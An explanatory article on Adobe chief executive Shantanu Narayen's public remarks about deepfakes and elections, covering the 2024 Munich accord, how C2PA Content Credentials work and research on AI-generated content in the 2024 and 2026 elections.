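# Shantanu Narayen on deepfakes, misinformation and AI in elections

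## What has Shantanu Narayen said about deepfakes and trust?

Shantanu Narayen was chief executive of Adobe, the American software company that makes Photoshop, from December 2007 until December 2026. He joined from Pictra in 1998, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s CEO is Just Not on the Same Wavelength as Artists* (2024). As chief executive, he moved Adobe from boxed software to subscriptions. In March 2026, Adobe (2026) announced that he would step down once the board named a successor. On 3 September, Adobe (2026) named Anil Chakravarthy, the head of its customer-experience business, to take over on 1 December, when Narayen would become executive chair.

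Interviewers ask Narayen about fakes because his company, Adobe, sells tools that can make them. People have altered photographs in Photoshop since 1990, and Adobe now offers Firefly, a family of generative AI models that produce pictures from written descriptions. Narayen gives few long interviews, so he has said little on the subject himself. Much of Adobe's detailed argument comes from its lawyer Dana Rao and from Andy Parsons, who runs its authenticity programme.

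A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears to show a real person or event. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from, who made it and how they changed it. Detection means judging from the content itself whether AI made or altered it, usually with a classifier, which is software trained on examples to tell one kind of thing from another.

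Adobe has put most of its effort into provenance. In 2019 it founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a coalition that promotes provenance labels. Twitter and The New York Times were the other founding members, according to B&T's *Adobe Announces Content Authenticity Initiative Expansions To Counter Deep Fakes*, and Adobe Research now counts more than 6,000 members. A separate standards body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the technical specification, also called C2PA. Adobe set up this body with Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic, and the C2PA released its first specification in January 2022. Labels that follow the specification are called Content Credentials. They consist of cryptographically signed provenance data attached to a file, which a site or app can show to the viewer.

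### An "obligation to seek the truth"

In an interview Forbes published on 29 June 2022, Narayen presented provenance as Adobe's answer to manipulated photos and video. FutureParty's *Adobe’s CEO wants to fight the deepfakes he helped create* described his idea as a digital trail that lets people see who is responsible for an image and what they did to it. The newsletter doubted that such labels could do much in a culture where people click without checking, but it also quoted his remark that individuals have an "obligation to seek the truth."

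The photography site PetaPixel criticized this a week later in *Adobe’s CEO Says Identifying the Deepfakes it Helped Make is Your Job* (2022), complaining that companies were shifting part of the blame for what they had created onto the public. The headline goes further than Narayen did, since in the same interview he also described what Adobe was building. But the complaint has some merit, because viewers can check only if they have something to check, and in June 2022 the C2PA specification was five months old.

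### Washington Post Live, March 2024

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, interviewed Narayen for Washington Post Live on 5 March 2024. Eighteen days earlier, Adobe had signed the Munich accord, a voluntary pledge by technology companies about deceptive AI in that year's elections. Fowler began with a common objection to defenses of AI image tools, asking what was different now, given that people could already use Photoshop to lie.

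Narayen agreed that the problem is old. In an exchange that NAB Amplify reported, he said the change is in how easily and quickly people can create content. Adobe's own figures support this. In a statement for the US Senate, Parsons said Adobe's image model had produced over three billion pictures in its first eight months, or more than twelve million a day. Very few of those can have been deepfakes, but Photoshop users never made pictures at anything like that rate, and forgers no longer need skill or an afternoon to make a fake.

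Narayen concluded from this that toolmakers and distributors have a duty to specify how someone made a piece of content and to give it a history. He pointedly included the Post, itself a C2PA member, among the distributors. He then claimed that Adobe and its partners had already built credentials that identify "definitively" who created something, whether AI was involved and how the work changed along the way. "Definitively" is too strong, because it applies at most to files that carry credentials, and viewers learn nothing definite about a file without them. He thought the remaining task was to train consumers to want to "interrogate" what they see by asking who created it and when.

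Fowler pressed Narayen on how much of the work should fall to the viewer, citing Adobe's stock-image marketplace, which had been selling AI-generated pictures of the Israel-Gaza war. Adobe had defended releasing the pictures by saying they were labeled as AI-generated. Fowler asked whether the episode proved that the public was not ready to tell such images from originals.

Narayen conceded that consumers are not solely responsible for working out whether AI made an image, and that creators and distributors also have a role. But he said consumers still have some responsibility because they are the ones who consume the content. He also defended the marketplace, saying that Adobe offers creative content, not editorial content, and that some people had tried to pass off depictions of actual events as creative work, which Adobe had to moderate or remove.

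In that second part, Narayen's remedy was moderation, a company's decision that some material should not be on sale. Yet the pictures were already labeled when Adobe sold them, which is what his whole approach tries to achieve. The distinction between creative and editorial content also does little for a reader who later sees the picture elsewhere under a news headline. Narayen did not explain what should happen then, apart from saying that the more a publisher like the Post promotes Content Credentials, the more the public will learn.

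Then Fowler asked about people who will never label their work. Narayen replied that "the good guys are going to want to put content credentials in", and that teaching consumers to beware would be one step. NAB Amplify's reporter judged that he "doesn't really have an answer", which is a fair reading of his words. But his reply implies an argument that everything else he has said depends on. If honest makers routinely label their work, a missing label becomes a reason for doubt, and forgers expose their fakes by not labeling them. This works only if nearly all honest material carries a label. Until then, people will have the same reason to doubt a witness's unlabeled video from an old phone.

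He ended the subject in good spirits, confident that companies and governments would work together and get through it responsibly.

### The exchange on Decoder, May 2024

Later in March, Narayen gave the opening keynote at Adobe Summit, the company's conference for business customers. According to M+E Daily's *Adobe CEO* report, his main theme was how AI would let companies rethink the way they deal with customers. He gave his fullest public discussion of elections two months after the Post interview, on Decoder, the technology site The Verge's interview podcast. Tecknowloggy's *Why Adobe CEO Shantanu Narayen is confident we’ll all adapt to AI* (2024) reprints the transcript. The host, Nilay Patel, had wanted him on the show for years and told listeners he was making the most of the chance.

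Patel's opening question on the subject was narrow. It was an election year, people were worried about AI and misinformation, and he wanted to know whether there was a red line of capability that Narayen would not let Adobe's tools cross. Narayen did not take up the red line. He observed that something like half the world's population would be going to the polls within twelve months, said that Adobe was working with governments, and turned to provenance: how does somebody put a digital signature on a piece of content, to record where it came from? Adobe had brought in makers of cameras and PCs and companies that distribute content, he said, and had moved on to the matter of showing viewers a visible sign that a signature or watermark was there. (A signature of this kind sits in data attached to the file, while a watermark sits in the picture or sound itself. Narayen spoke of them almost interchangeably.)

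He then volunteered that getting consumers to withhold trust from any content until they have seen its credential was an "unsolved problem to some degree". He compared the credential to a nutrition label on food, as Parsons had in the Senate statement, but added that not everybody reads the label before eating. He maintained that the infrastructure was there and that the rest was "change management with society".

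The food comparison has a second flaw, which neither man raised. The United States and many other countries legally require packaged food to carry the label, so a box without one stands out and gets its maker into trouble. Content Credentials, as Narayen described them, were voluntary. His comparison therefore doesn't account for the people Fowler had asked about in March.

Patel doubted that consumers would read the labels, and told Narayen that what he was describing "sounds a little bit naive." He cited a doctored picture of Mark Zuckerberg with a beard that had been going round. Nobody who saw it had asked for a nutrition label, he said. They had said it was a cool picture, and Zuckerberg had played along with the joke. That case was innocent, but Patel argued that extremely polarised voters in an overheated election would be no more likely to read a label. He asked whether Narayen was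 saying this because it was convenient or because he merely hoped that people would start reading the labels.

Narayen conceded that the last step is getting consumers to care, and he narrowed the goal to information that matters, since everyone knows that some pictures are made in fun. That is a reasonable reply to the Zuckerberg example, but it does not address Patel's point about voters. He had argued that people who badly want a damaging picture of the other side's candidate to be true have a motive not to look, and a label can inform only people who are willing to consider it.

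As a precedent, he recalled that when people began to do business on the internet, they wanted to see HTTPS, the sign of an encrypted connection, so that they knew their credit card details were safe. But he agreed with Patel that the question of "when consumers will care and what percentage of consumers will care" was unsolved. He said Adobe's job was to build the infrastructure, which it had done, and to educate people, which it was doing. He added that there was still "a missing step in all of this" and that Adobe was "all ears" if Patel had other ideas.

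This is an unusually frank admission for a chief executive promoting his company's programme. He treats the technology as finished and sees the remaining problem as a lack of public demand. But consumers can care about a label only if the site they are using displays it, so distributors may be as responsible for the missing step as consumers are. He had made the same point to Fowler about the Post, but on Decoder he mentioned distributors only as partners who had already signed up.

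Patel asked again about a red line, and this time Narayen named two limits. Adobe had in the past taken steps in Photoshop over images of currency, and it had also drawn a line at pornography. Beyond that, he said, it was "a judgment call" that the company would keep refining. Neither example concerns elections, or realistic pictures of real people doing things they never did. A ban on altering pictures of real people would make no sense in Photoshop, where that is much of the ordinary work, but an image generator that works from written requests can be built to block requests for a named candidate. Narayen did not say whether Adobe's generator should do this, although that was the obvious form of the question in May 2024.

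He took a similar view of responsibility elsewhere in the same conversation. He said that Photoshop users who upload a picture for the software to match its style are responsible for having the rights to it. Asked whether AI was reliable enough to summarise documents, he answered "It's getting better, but no", and pointed out that Adobe's summaries link back to the passages they draw on. In both cases, as with Content Credentials, Adobe gives people a way to act responsibly or to check, and relies on them to use it.

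### Did users ever learn to look for the padlock?

Narayen's answer to Patel depends heavily on the HTTPS comparison, because it is his only example of the public acquiring the habit he hopes for. The comparison is partly sound. In the early years of online shopping, banks and shops did tell customers to look for the padlock that browsers displayed beside the address of an encrypted page, and some customers surely looked for it.

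However, encryption became normal on the web because the payment-card industry and browser makers pushed sites to adopt it, not because shoppers insisted on it. The card industry's security rules obliged merchants to encrypt card numbers in transit, whether or not shoppers checked. From July 2018 Google's Chrome marked every unencrypted page as "Not secure", which gave site owners a reason to encrypt and meant that visitors didn't have to remember to check. In 2023 Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar, partly because so many users thought it meant that a site was trustworthy. It meant only that nobody could eavesdrop on the connection, and by then nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had padlocks too.

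So the precedent supports a different policy from the one Narayen drew from it. It suggests that a safety signal works when the companies between the user and the content check it automatically and warn when it is missing, and that public education alone leaves people misunderstanding the symbol. People could misunderstand Content Credentials in the same way, since a valid signature on a photograph shows who vouches for its history but not whether the caption is honest.

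Copying the browsers would not be simple either. Chrome could warn about unencrypted pages because most sites had already switched to encryption and the rest could do so cheaply. As long as most cameras and editing programs do not add credentials, a social network that put a warning on every picture without them would be warning people about genuine pictures. Shoppers also had a reason to heed the padlock, because their own money was at risk. A partisan who shares a fake loses nothing and may win applause, so the shopping example applies least to Patel's polarised voters.

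### 2025 and 2026

After the 2024 elections Narayen said little in public about deepfakes. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, interviewed him on Masters of Scale in early 2025 and introduced the conversation as one about staying nimble, curious and competitive while running a company of more than 30,000 people. In May 2025 Narayen spoke at WAVES, an Indian government summit on media and entertainment in Mumbai, and set out a four-part strategy for the country's creator economy. The Reel Stars reported the four parts as more production, new ways for creators to earn, a workforce with AI skills and support for local entrepreneurs, none of which concerned authenticity.

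The exception is the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, where Narayen spoke at a session of company heads with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), he announced free AI tools for students and a content-authenticity initiative. In a public conversation with Sunil Bharti Mittal, the founder of the telecoms group Bharti Enterprises, he added that companies like Adobe must take a lead on authenticity because they help to produce the "world's content" (quoted in Infinity Compliance's *AI advantage in the next few years, cannot just be the model*).

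In the same conversation, Narayen made his broadest statement on the subject, that every piece of information should have "the provenance and the watermark" so that people could know what is real and what is fake. The Indian news agency ANI's report, published by Editorji as *AI integral to networks, India well positioned to lead with open standards*, presents the statement as a reference to Modi's emphasis on authenticity, so Narayen may have been relaying the prime minister's wish. If the words are his own view, they mark a change from 2024, when he expected "the good guys" to sign up and hoped that the public would notice. A rule for every piece of information would have to apply to people who do not want to follow it. ANI reported nothing from him about who would enforce such a rule or what would happen to material without a mark.

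Narayen told Mittal that some companies will always want to keep things proprietary, which will conflict with the public good, but that open standards have helped technologies reach the whole world. He gave Adobe's PDF format as the example. PDF is a more favorable precedent for him than HTTPS in one respect, because nobody had to force people to use it. They adopted it because they needed to open the documents that others sent them. Provenance data doesn't give people a similar reason to adopt it, because a photograph opens just as well without Content Credentials.

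In April 2026 Narayen gave his last Adobe Summit keynote as chief executive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he urged business leaders to be more ambitious about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In its summary of the talk, Adobe lists creative control, trust and brand integrity among the things a company should keep while AI produces its marketing.

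## What did Adobe sign in Munich, and what followed?

Adobe signed the Munich accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders. Twenty companies signed that day, including the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and the social networks TikTok and X. A later list from the conference has 27 names. The additions include the code-hosting site GitHub and TrueMedia, a nonprofit that ran a free deepfake detector. Midjourney, then one of the most popular image generators, is on neither list.

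### What the companies promised

The companies defined the problem fairly narrowly. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that misrepresent how a candidate, an election official or another key figure looks, sounds or acts. The term also covers AI-generated material that misinforms voters about when, where and how they can vote. An AI-generated poster with the wrong polling date would count, even if it showed no real person.

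The accord does not cover written text, such as a fabricated news article or a chatbot's wrong answer about polling hours. The companies also excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers. They acknowledged that "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing, can also deceive voters, but made no specific commitment about them. Cheapfakes include forgeries made with the traditional tools in Adobe's Photoshop.

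The signatories made eight commitments, to run through 2024:

| Commitment, in plain words | Provenance or detection? |
|---|---|
| Develop technology that identifies realistic AI-made images or certifies where content came from | Either or both, plus separate promises to invest in provenance and to work toward attaching machine-readable data to AI-made material |
| Assess their own AI models for the risk of producing deceptive election content | Neither |
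| Try to find such content on their own platforms | Either or both |
| Respond appropriately to what they find, for example with published rules or notices to viewers | Neither directly, but a company must first find the content |
| Share good practice, tools and technical signals with one another | Either or both |
| Tell the public how they deal with such content | Neither, though updates on provenance research count |
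| Keep consulting academics and civil society groups | Neither |
| Support public education about the problem | Neither |

The accord calls for both provenance and detection, but its main technical commitment joins them with "and/or", so no single company had to pursue both. Adobe could concentrate on provenance and still meet the commitment. The accord also counts reading a provenance label as a form of detection, so a social network could do some detection without running a classifier. It acknowledges that no combination of these methods could fully remove the risk.

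Much of the wording is soft. The companies said they were "seeking to" detect fakes and "working toward" labeling them, with no targets or penalties. According to the AI Elections Accord's launch announcement, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the commitments apply only where they are relevant to each company's services. That is reasonable for Arm, which designs processors and has no posts to moderate, but it left each company to judge its own duties. The American media-reform group Free Press called the pledge "more empty promises" in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), issued the same day.

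Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, spoke for the company at the launch. He welcomed the effort to build infrastructure that gives people context for what they see online, and called for media literacy campaigns to teach people that they "can't trust everything they see and hear online". He did not mention classifiers. The announcement does not quote Narayen, but Linda Yaccarino of X was the only chief executive among the ten company representatives it quotes. Narayen appears to have made no public statement about the accord.

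### Adobe's record under the accord

Adobe reported on its work in September 2024, in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). It was attaching Content Credentials to images made with Firefly, had released an open-source video player that displays them, and had helped raise the CAI's membership to more than 3,300. It had also worked with the party conventions that summer to add credentials to official campaign materials, and had supported a media literacy curriculum for students. Nearly all of this concerns provenance, and Adobe had begun some of it well before Munich. The update contains nothing about testing Firefly for election risks or about detecting fakes.

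Adobe explained the missing detection work in a letter to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had written to the signatories in May 2024 to ask what they were doing. According to a summary by the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University's law school, Adobe replied that it did not believe detection tools were accurate enough yet. It supported research on them and would use them once they were reliable. To identify AI-generated work on Adobe Stock, its image marketplace, it relied on contributors' labels and standard identifiers in the files.

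The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed all 27 signatories. Companies had three chances to report their work: Warner's letter, the September update, and a request from the Center in December 2024. The reviewers rated each answer against the eight commitments and kept each company's best rating on each commitment. They accepted every claim without checking it, so the ratings measure only how fully a company described its work.

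By this generous method, Adobe met four commitments: developing technology, cooperating with the industry, consulting civil society and educating the public. It partly met its commitments to find deceptive content, respond to it and be open with the public. The reviewers marked the commitment to assess models as not met because Adobe had not addressed it, but this does not prove that Adobe never tested Firefly. Adobe was not among the twelve companies that answered the Center's own request.

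The reviewers also noted that Adobe cited no content rules that directly addressed elections or misinformation. Other signatories were more specific. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, told Warner that it blocked the cloning of active political candidates' voices, and OpenAI said it trained its systems to reject requests for images of real people. Both limits are versions of the red line that Patel asked Narayen about on Decoder.

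Many other companies also reported poorly. Although 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half submitted a progress update or answered the Brennan Center. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024), the senator complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how companies enforced their policies. He also worried that they had no robust, standard way to share information about fakes, with the election less than 100 days away. The accord had no common measures or outside auditor, so nobody can say with confidence whether it prevented any deepfakes.

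### What Adobe's surveys can show

Adobe also commissioned a series of opinion surveys. For its Future of Trust study, Adobe (2024) surveyed 6,077 adults in March: 2,012 in the United States, 2,002 in Britain, 1,043 in France and 1,020 in Germany. Of the Americans, 80 percent believed that misinformation and harmful deepfakes would affect future elections, as did 67 percent in France, the lowest share of the four countries. Between 79 and 88 percent in each country said the right tools to verify online content were essential. Rao said the results showed a need to educate consumers and to adopt "protective technologies like Content Credentials".

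A second American survey, of 2,002 adults, followed in September. Adobe (2024) reported that 94 percent were concerned that misinformation would affect the coming election and that 44 percent said misinformation had misled them in the past three months. Seventy-four percent had doubted photos or videos on reputable news sites, and 95 percent thought it important to see "attribution details" on election content, meaning facts such as who made it and whether they used AI.

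Both samples came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for surveys, so the percentages may not match those of the whole population. More importantly, Adobe asked people whether they would like more information, which is easy to say yes to. In the survey, 95 percent said they value attribution details, but it did not measure how many would click on a label while scrolling, and Narayen called that question unsolved. Adobe also has an interest in the answer. Quartz (2024) reported that Adobe makes no money from the CAI or the C2PA, and the standard is free to use, but Adobe sells the creative software that applies the labels, and Parsons told the site that Adobe's Creative Cloud customers want such tools.

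Before Australia's 2025 election, Adobe (2025) announced that its research showed political deepfakes were rising. But its survey measured perception, finding that 77 percent of 1,010 voting-age Australians believed political deepfakes had increased. Only 12 percent of respondents felt very confident that they could spot one, so their belief is weak evidence of an actual increase.

Independent polls also show that the public is worried, though their figures are less dramatic than Adobe's. Quartz cited an Axios survey in which 53 percent of Americans thought AI misinformation would affect who won in 2024, a stricter question than Adobe's. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reported that concern about AI spreading misinformation remained elevated two years later.

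### How much harm did deepfakes do in 2024?

Researchers who counted actual cases found fewer than the surveys might suggest. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. For each case, they judged whether the maker intended to deceive and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

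Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For instance, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to speak with voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a hired editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars each. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election.

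From this they argued that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People look for material that fits what they already believe and will accept a crude fake if it does, so more or better fakes change few minds. This is close to Patel's objection that polarized voters would not read a label, and it weakens the case for detection as much as for provenance.

The study's database of publicly known cases will miss fakes that nobody noticed or reported, as the two men acknowledged, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries over a longer period. The study also compares costs for one fake at a time, but a few hundred dollars per video becomes a large sum over a thousand videos. In the best-known American case, a January robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. It cost $1 and took 20 minutes to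 make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may help to explain why it was not repeated.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar conclusion by following elections as they happened. In May 2024 its researchers reported signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. They then tracked fakes that went viral that summer. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they counted 16 confirmed cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The institute said in evidence to Parliament that the effect was small because AI produced little of the misleading content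 in circulation and the people who consumed deepfakes mostly agreed with them already.

Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) quotes the institute's finding of "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the American campaign. Sam Stockwell, who led the research, found no sign that AI had changed an election result. But in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024), he warned against complacency and said researchers needed better access to data from social media platforms. Without that access, they can count viral posts but can't easily tell who saw them or what those people did next.

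In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) also judged that AI disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". They wrote the paper for the Munich Security Conference, which hosted the accord.

The Brennan Center's reviewers replied that a search for changed election results misses slower damage to the information voters rely on, and that the tactics of 2024 were probably only a beginning. Before the election, Parsons had similarly told Quartz that AI's effect "won't be the end of civilization and democracy" but would get worse over time without proper checks. A count of fakes also cannot measure the liar's dividend, which Kapoor and Narayanan set aside. This is the advantage a liar gains when people know fakes exist and he can dismiss real evidence as fake.

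The 2024 elections may also be a poor guide to later ones. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, to limit their legal and reputational risks. If fear of those risks held people back in 2024, cheaper tools weren't the main thing to watch. Deepfakes could multiply as soon as campaigns decided that the consequences of using them would be minor.

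### From the accord to the 2026 midterms

The commitments expired at the end of 2024. In early 2025 Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an article that called for a longer-term approach and criticized the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks. The conference held a roundtable on the accord that February, but the companies do not appear to have renewed it or agreed on a successor for the 2026 US midterms. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that companies were issuing separate statements in June and noted that Microsoft, which had taken a leading role in Munich, did not appear to have updated its plans.

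Warner tried to revive the pledges on 16 March 2026 by writing to Narayen, and in the same terms to other chief executives, citing the accord and the C2PA. Warner (2026) urged companies that make AI models and editing software to attach content credentials and prominent visible watermarks to media made with their products. He also wanted them to share their detection methods with distributors and news organizations, and to give victims of impersonation a way to report it. He was again asking for both approaches, including the one Adobe had told him in 2024 was not ready.

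Adobe acted on the first request. Its *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) describes a rollout during August that automatically adds C2PA data to content customers create or edit with AI across its main product lines. The document gives new regulations as the reason and does not mention the accord.

By then American campaigns had lost much of their caution. The week before Warner's letter, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that in October the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, against $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project, an academic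 group that tracks political advertising, called the new figure almost certainly too low because AI use is hard to detect. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

Some of the ads fit the Munich definition if viewers found them convincing. Xinhua described one in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughs at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In another, James Fishback, who was seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Florida, hosts a party with Iranian leaders. Much of the AI content carried no notice of AI use. But the totals count every ad identified as AI-generated, including any that were harmless or obviously unreal, so the $187 million figure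 does not measure deception.

These ads also differed in source from the anonymous forgeries many people had feared in 2024. Federal law requires a campaign committee to put its name on its advertising, so viewers can already find out who paid for a party's ad, but they may not learn that the scene in it never happened.

Foreign operators were also active, though they did not always use pictures. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The accord would not have covered such articles even if it had still been in force.

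How far any of this changed votes is unknown. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect was yet to be seen. The spending figures don't measure that effect. They record what campaigns paid to show voters the ads, and campaigns would probably have spent much of that money on advertising anyway.

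## Why does Adobe favour provenance labels over detection alone?

When Adobe told Senator Warner in 2024 that detection tools were not accurate enough to use, it was repeating what Dana Rao and Andy Parsons had argued in public for years. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Detection is an arms race. Forgers keep finding ways past the latest detectors, so the public can't rely on detectors.
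2. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they may stop believing true things too.
3. Honest makers therefore need a way to prove that their work is real.

By October 2020, Rao saw detection as an "arms race" with no end in sight and thought that if manipulated images became common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth" (Vanian, 2020, *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes*). In April 2023, he called the race "frankly, insoluble" (Barrett, 2023, *How Adobe plans to help you spot a deepfake*), though there he meant the whole effort to stop bad actors from spreading misinformation with AI tools, not only detection.

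Parsons was blunter in his November 2023 statement to the US Senate: "we believe detection is not the answer." He said that detectors make too many mistakes for the public to rely on them, and that their results often come after millions of people have seen the lie. His timing argument is weaker, because a social network can run a detector when someone uploads a file, before anyone else sees it.

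Parsons also argued that a bare "AI" label doesn't help viewers decide what to trust. A candidate might use AI to remove a distracting background from a photograph of herself shaking hands with voters, and the picture would still accurately show what happened. A detector that correctly spotted the editing would make the picture look suspect, while a record of the edits would show what she had changed.

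The case for provenance labels depends largely on how well detectors work. If detectors were reliable, anyone accused of faking a real video could use one to show it was real, and honest makers would have less need of labels.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a liar gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. He can get it without making a fake himself, as long as his audience finds the excuse plausible.

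CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*, the transcript of a March 2023 event at the Washington think tank, includes an example from Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, who had worked on Syria as an American diplomat. He said that Syrians risked their lives to film the war on their phones, but bad-faith opponents at the UN Security Council and elsewhere claimed the footage was fake, and the people who filmed it had no way to prove otherwise. Truepic and Microsoft had since built an app on the C2PA standard to document damage to cultural sites in Ukraine, so that the pictures would be harder to dismiss.

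Rao told the same audience that this loss of belief was the more serious half of the problem, because a democracy can't function if nobody believes a report of a war or a wildfire. Parsons told the Senate that people must first learn that they can't trust everything they see, and then that tools exist to check it. But if Adobe is right about the liar's dividend, teaching people to doubt could help liars until those tools are in common use.

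### How Content Credentials work

The signed record attached to a file, which the C2PA calls a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025).

Assertions are statements about the file, such as which device made it or whether AI was involved. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The hash therefore ties the manifest to one exact version of the file.

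The claim combines the assertions, and the camera or editing program signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid, the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim and nobody has altered it since.

A forger can create keys too, so the viewer's software must also check whose key it is. It does this using a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular signer. Browsers use the same kind of certificate for HTTPS. The C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities that meet its rules, and a signature counts as trusted if its certificate traces back to one of them. Signers can also add a time-stamp from an independent service. The time-stamp proves that the file existed at that moment and keeps the credential valid after the certificate expires.

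Editing adds to the record without overwriting it. C2PA recommends creating a new manifest at each significant event, such as an export from an editing program. The new manifest has its own hash and signature, and it lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", along with that version's manifest.

Because many websites delete the data attached to a file, the C2PA also supports two optional ways of recovering it:

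- **Invisible watermark:** software makes slight changes to the pixels that encode an identifier. Other software can later read the identifier and use it to look up a stored copy of the manifest.
- **Fingerprint:** software computes a code from the picture's visible features, without changing the picture, and searches a database for the same or a similar code. Since this can turn up a near-duplicate, C2PA recommends that a person review the match.

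Parsons told the Senate that Adobe's Verify website could recover credentials even from a screenshot, but only if someone had stored them in the cloud beforehand.

### One photograph, from camera to website

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture at a campaign rally with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera records the time and the device, computes the hash and signs the claim. An editor then crops and brightens the picture in a program that also supports the standard. The program checks the camera's manifest and records the result. On export, it writes a second manifest that lists the crop and the brightening, with a hash of the edited picture.

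The newspaper then publishes the picture on its website. A reader's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, checks the signature and looks up the certificate. If everything matches, the reader sees an icon and can click it to read the picture's history.

Suppose someone downloads the picture and changes one pixel but leaves the manifest in place. The hashes no longer match, so the reader's software reports that the credential is invalid. The hash doesn't show which pixel changed or whether the change mattered. A website that shrinks the picture to fit a phone screen without signing a new manifest causes the same failure as a forger who rewrites a protester's sign.

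A competent forger would delete the old manifest or replace it with one he signed himself. Deleting it makes the picture look like any other unlabeled file. The replacement might be valid, but it would not carry the newspaper's signature, so readers would have to notice who had signed it.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows that a particular signer vouched for a particular history and that nobody has changed the file or the record since. Whether the history is true depends on the signer. C2PA states that viewers cannot tell from provenance information alone whether content is "true, accurate or factual". A photographer can stage a scene, or photograph a fake on a screen, and the camera will sign the result.

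The core specification leaves the identities of people and organizations to optional extensions, so a credential may name only the software or device that signed it. This further weakens Narayen's claim that credentials identify "definitively" who created something.

Signing equipment can also fail. In 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after someone found that its Z6III camera could combine an inauthentic image with a real photograph and give the result a valid signature.

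A missing credential doesn't show whether media is authentic, because the maker may have used an old phone, a website may have deleted the data, or the photographer may have left it out for fear of reprisal. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and explains that it doesn't want unlabeled work to become universally less trusted. Rao went much further at the CSIS event, saying of authenticity symbols that "if you don't see it, then you shouldn't believe it." That advice would help liars until nearly all honest work carries a label.

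Parsons asked Congress to consider a narrower rule that would avoid much of this difficulty by requiring campaigns to put credentials on their online communications. A missing label on a supposed campaign video would then be a warning sign, because the campaign would have been required to add one. Voters still couldn't infer anything from a missing label on a bystander's video of the same candidate.

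### How well do detectors work?

Many of the clues that once exposed fakes have disappeared. As recently as 2023, Rao was advising people to count fingers to spot fakes. In Adobe Research's *Restoring Trust and Empowering Artists with Content Credentials* (2025), the scientist Shruti Agarwal recalls that most deepfakes she studied for her doctorate had trouble closing the lips on P, B and M sounds. She now works on watermarks that can be used to recover lost credentials.

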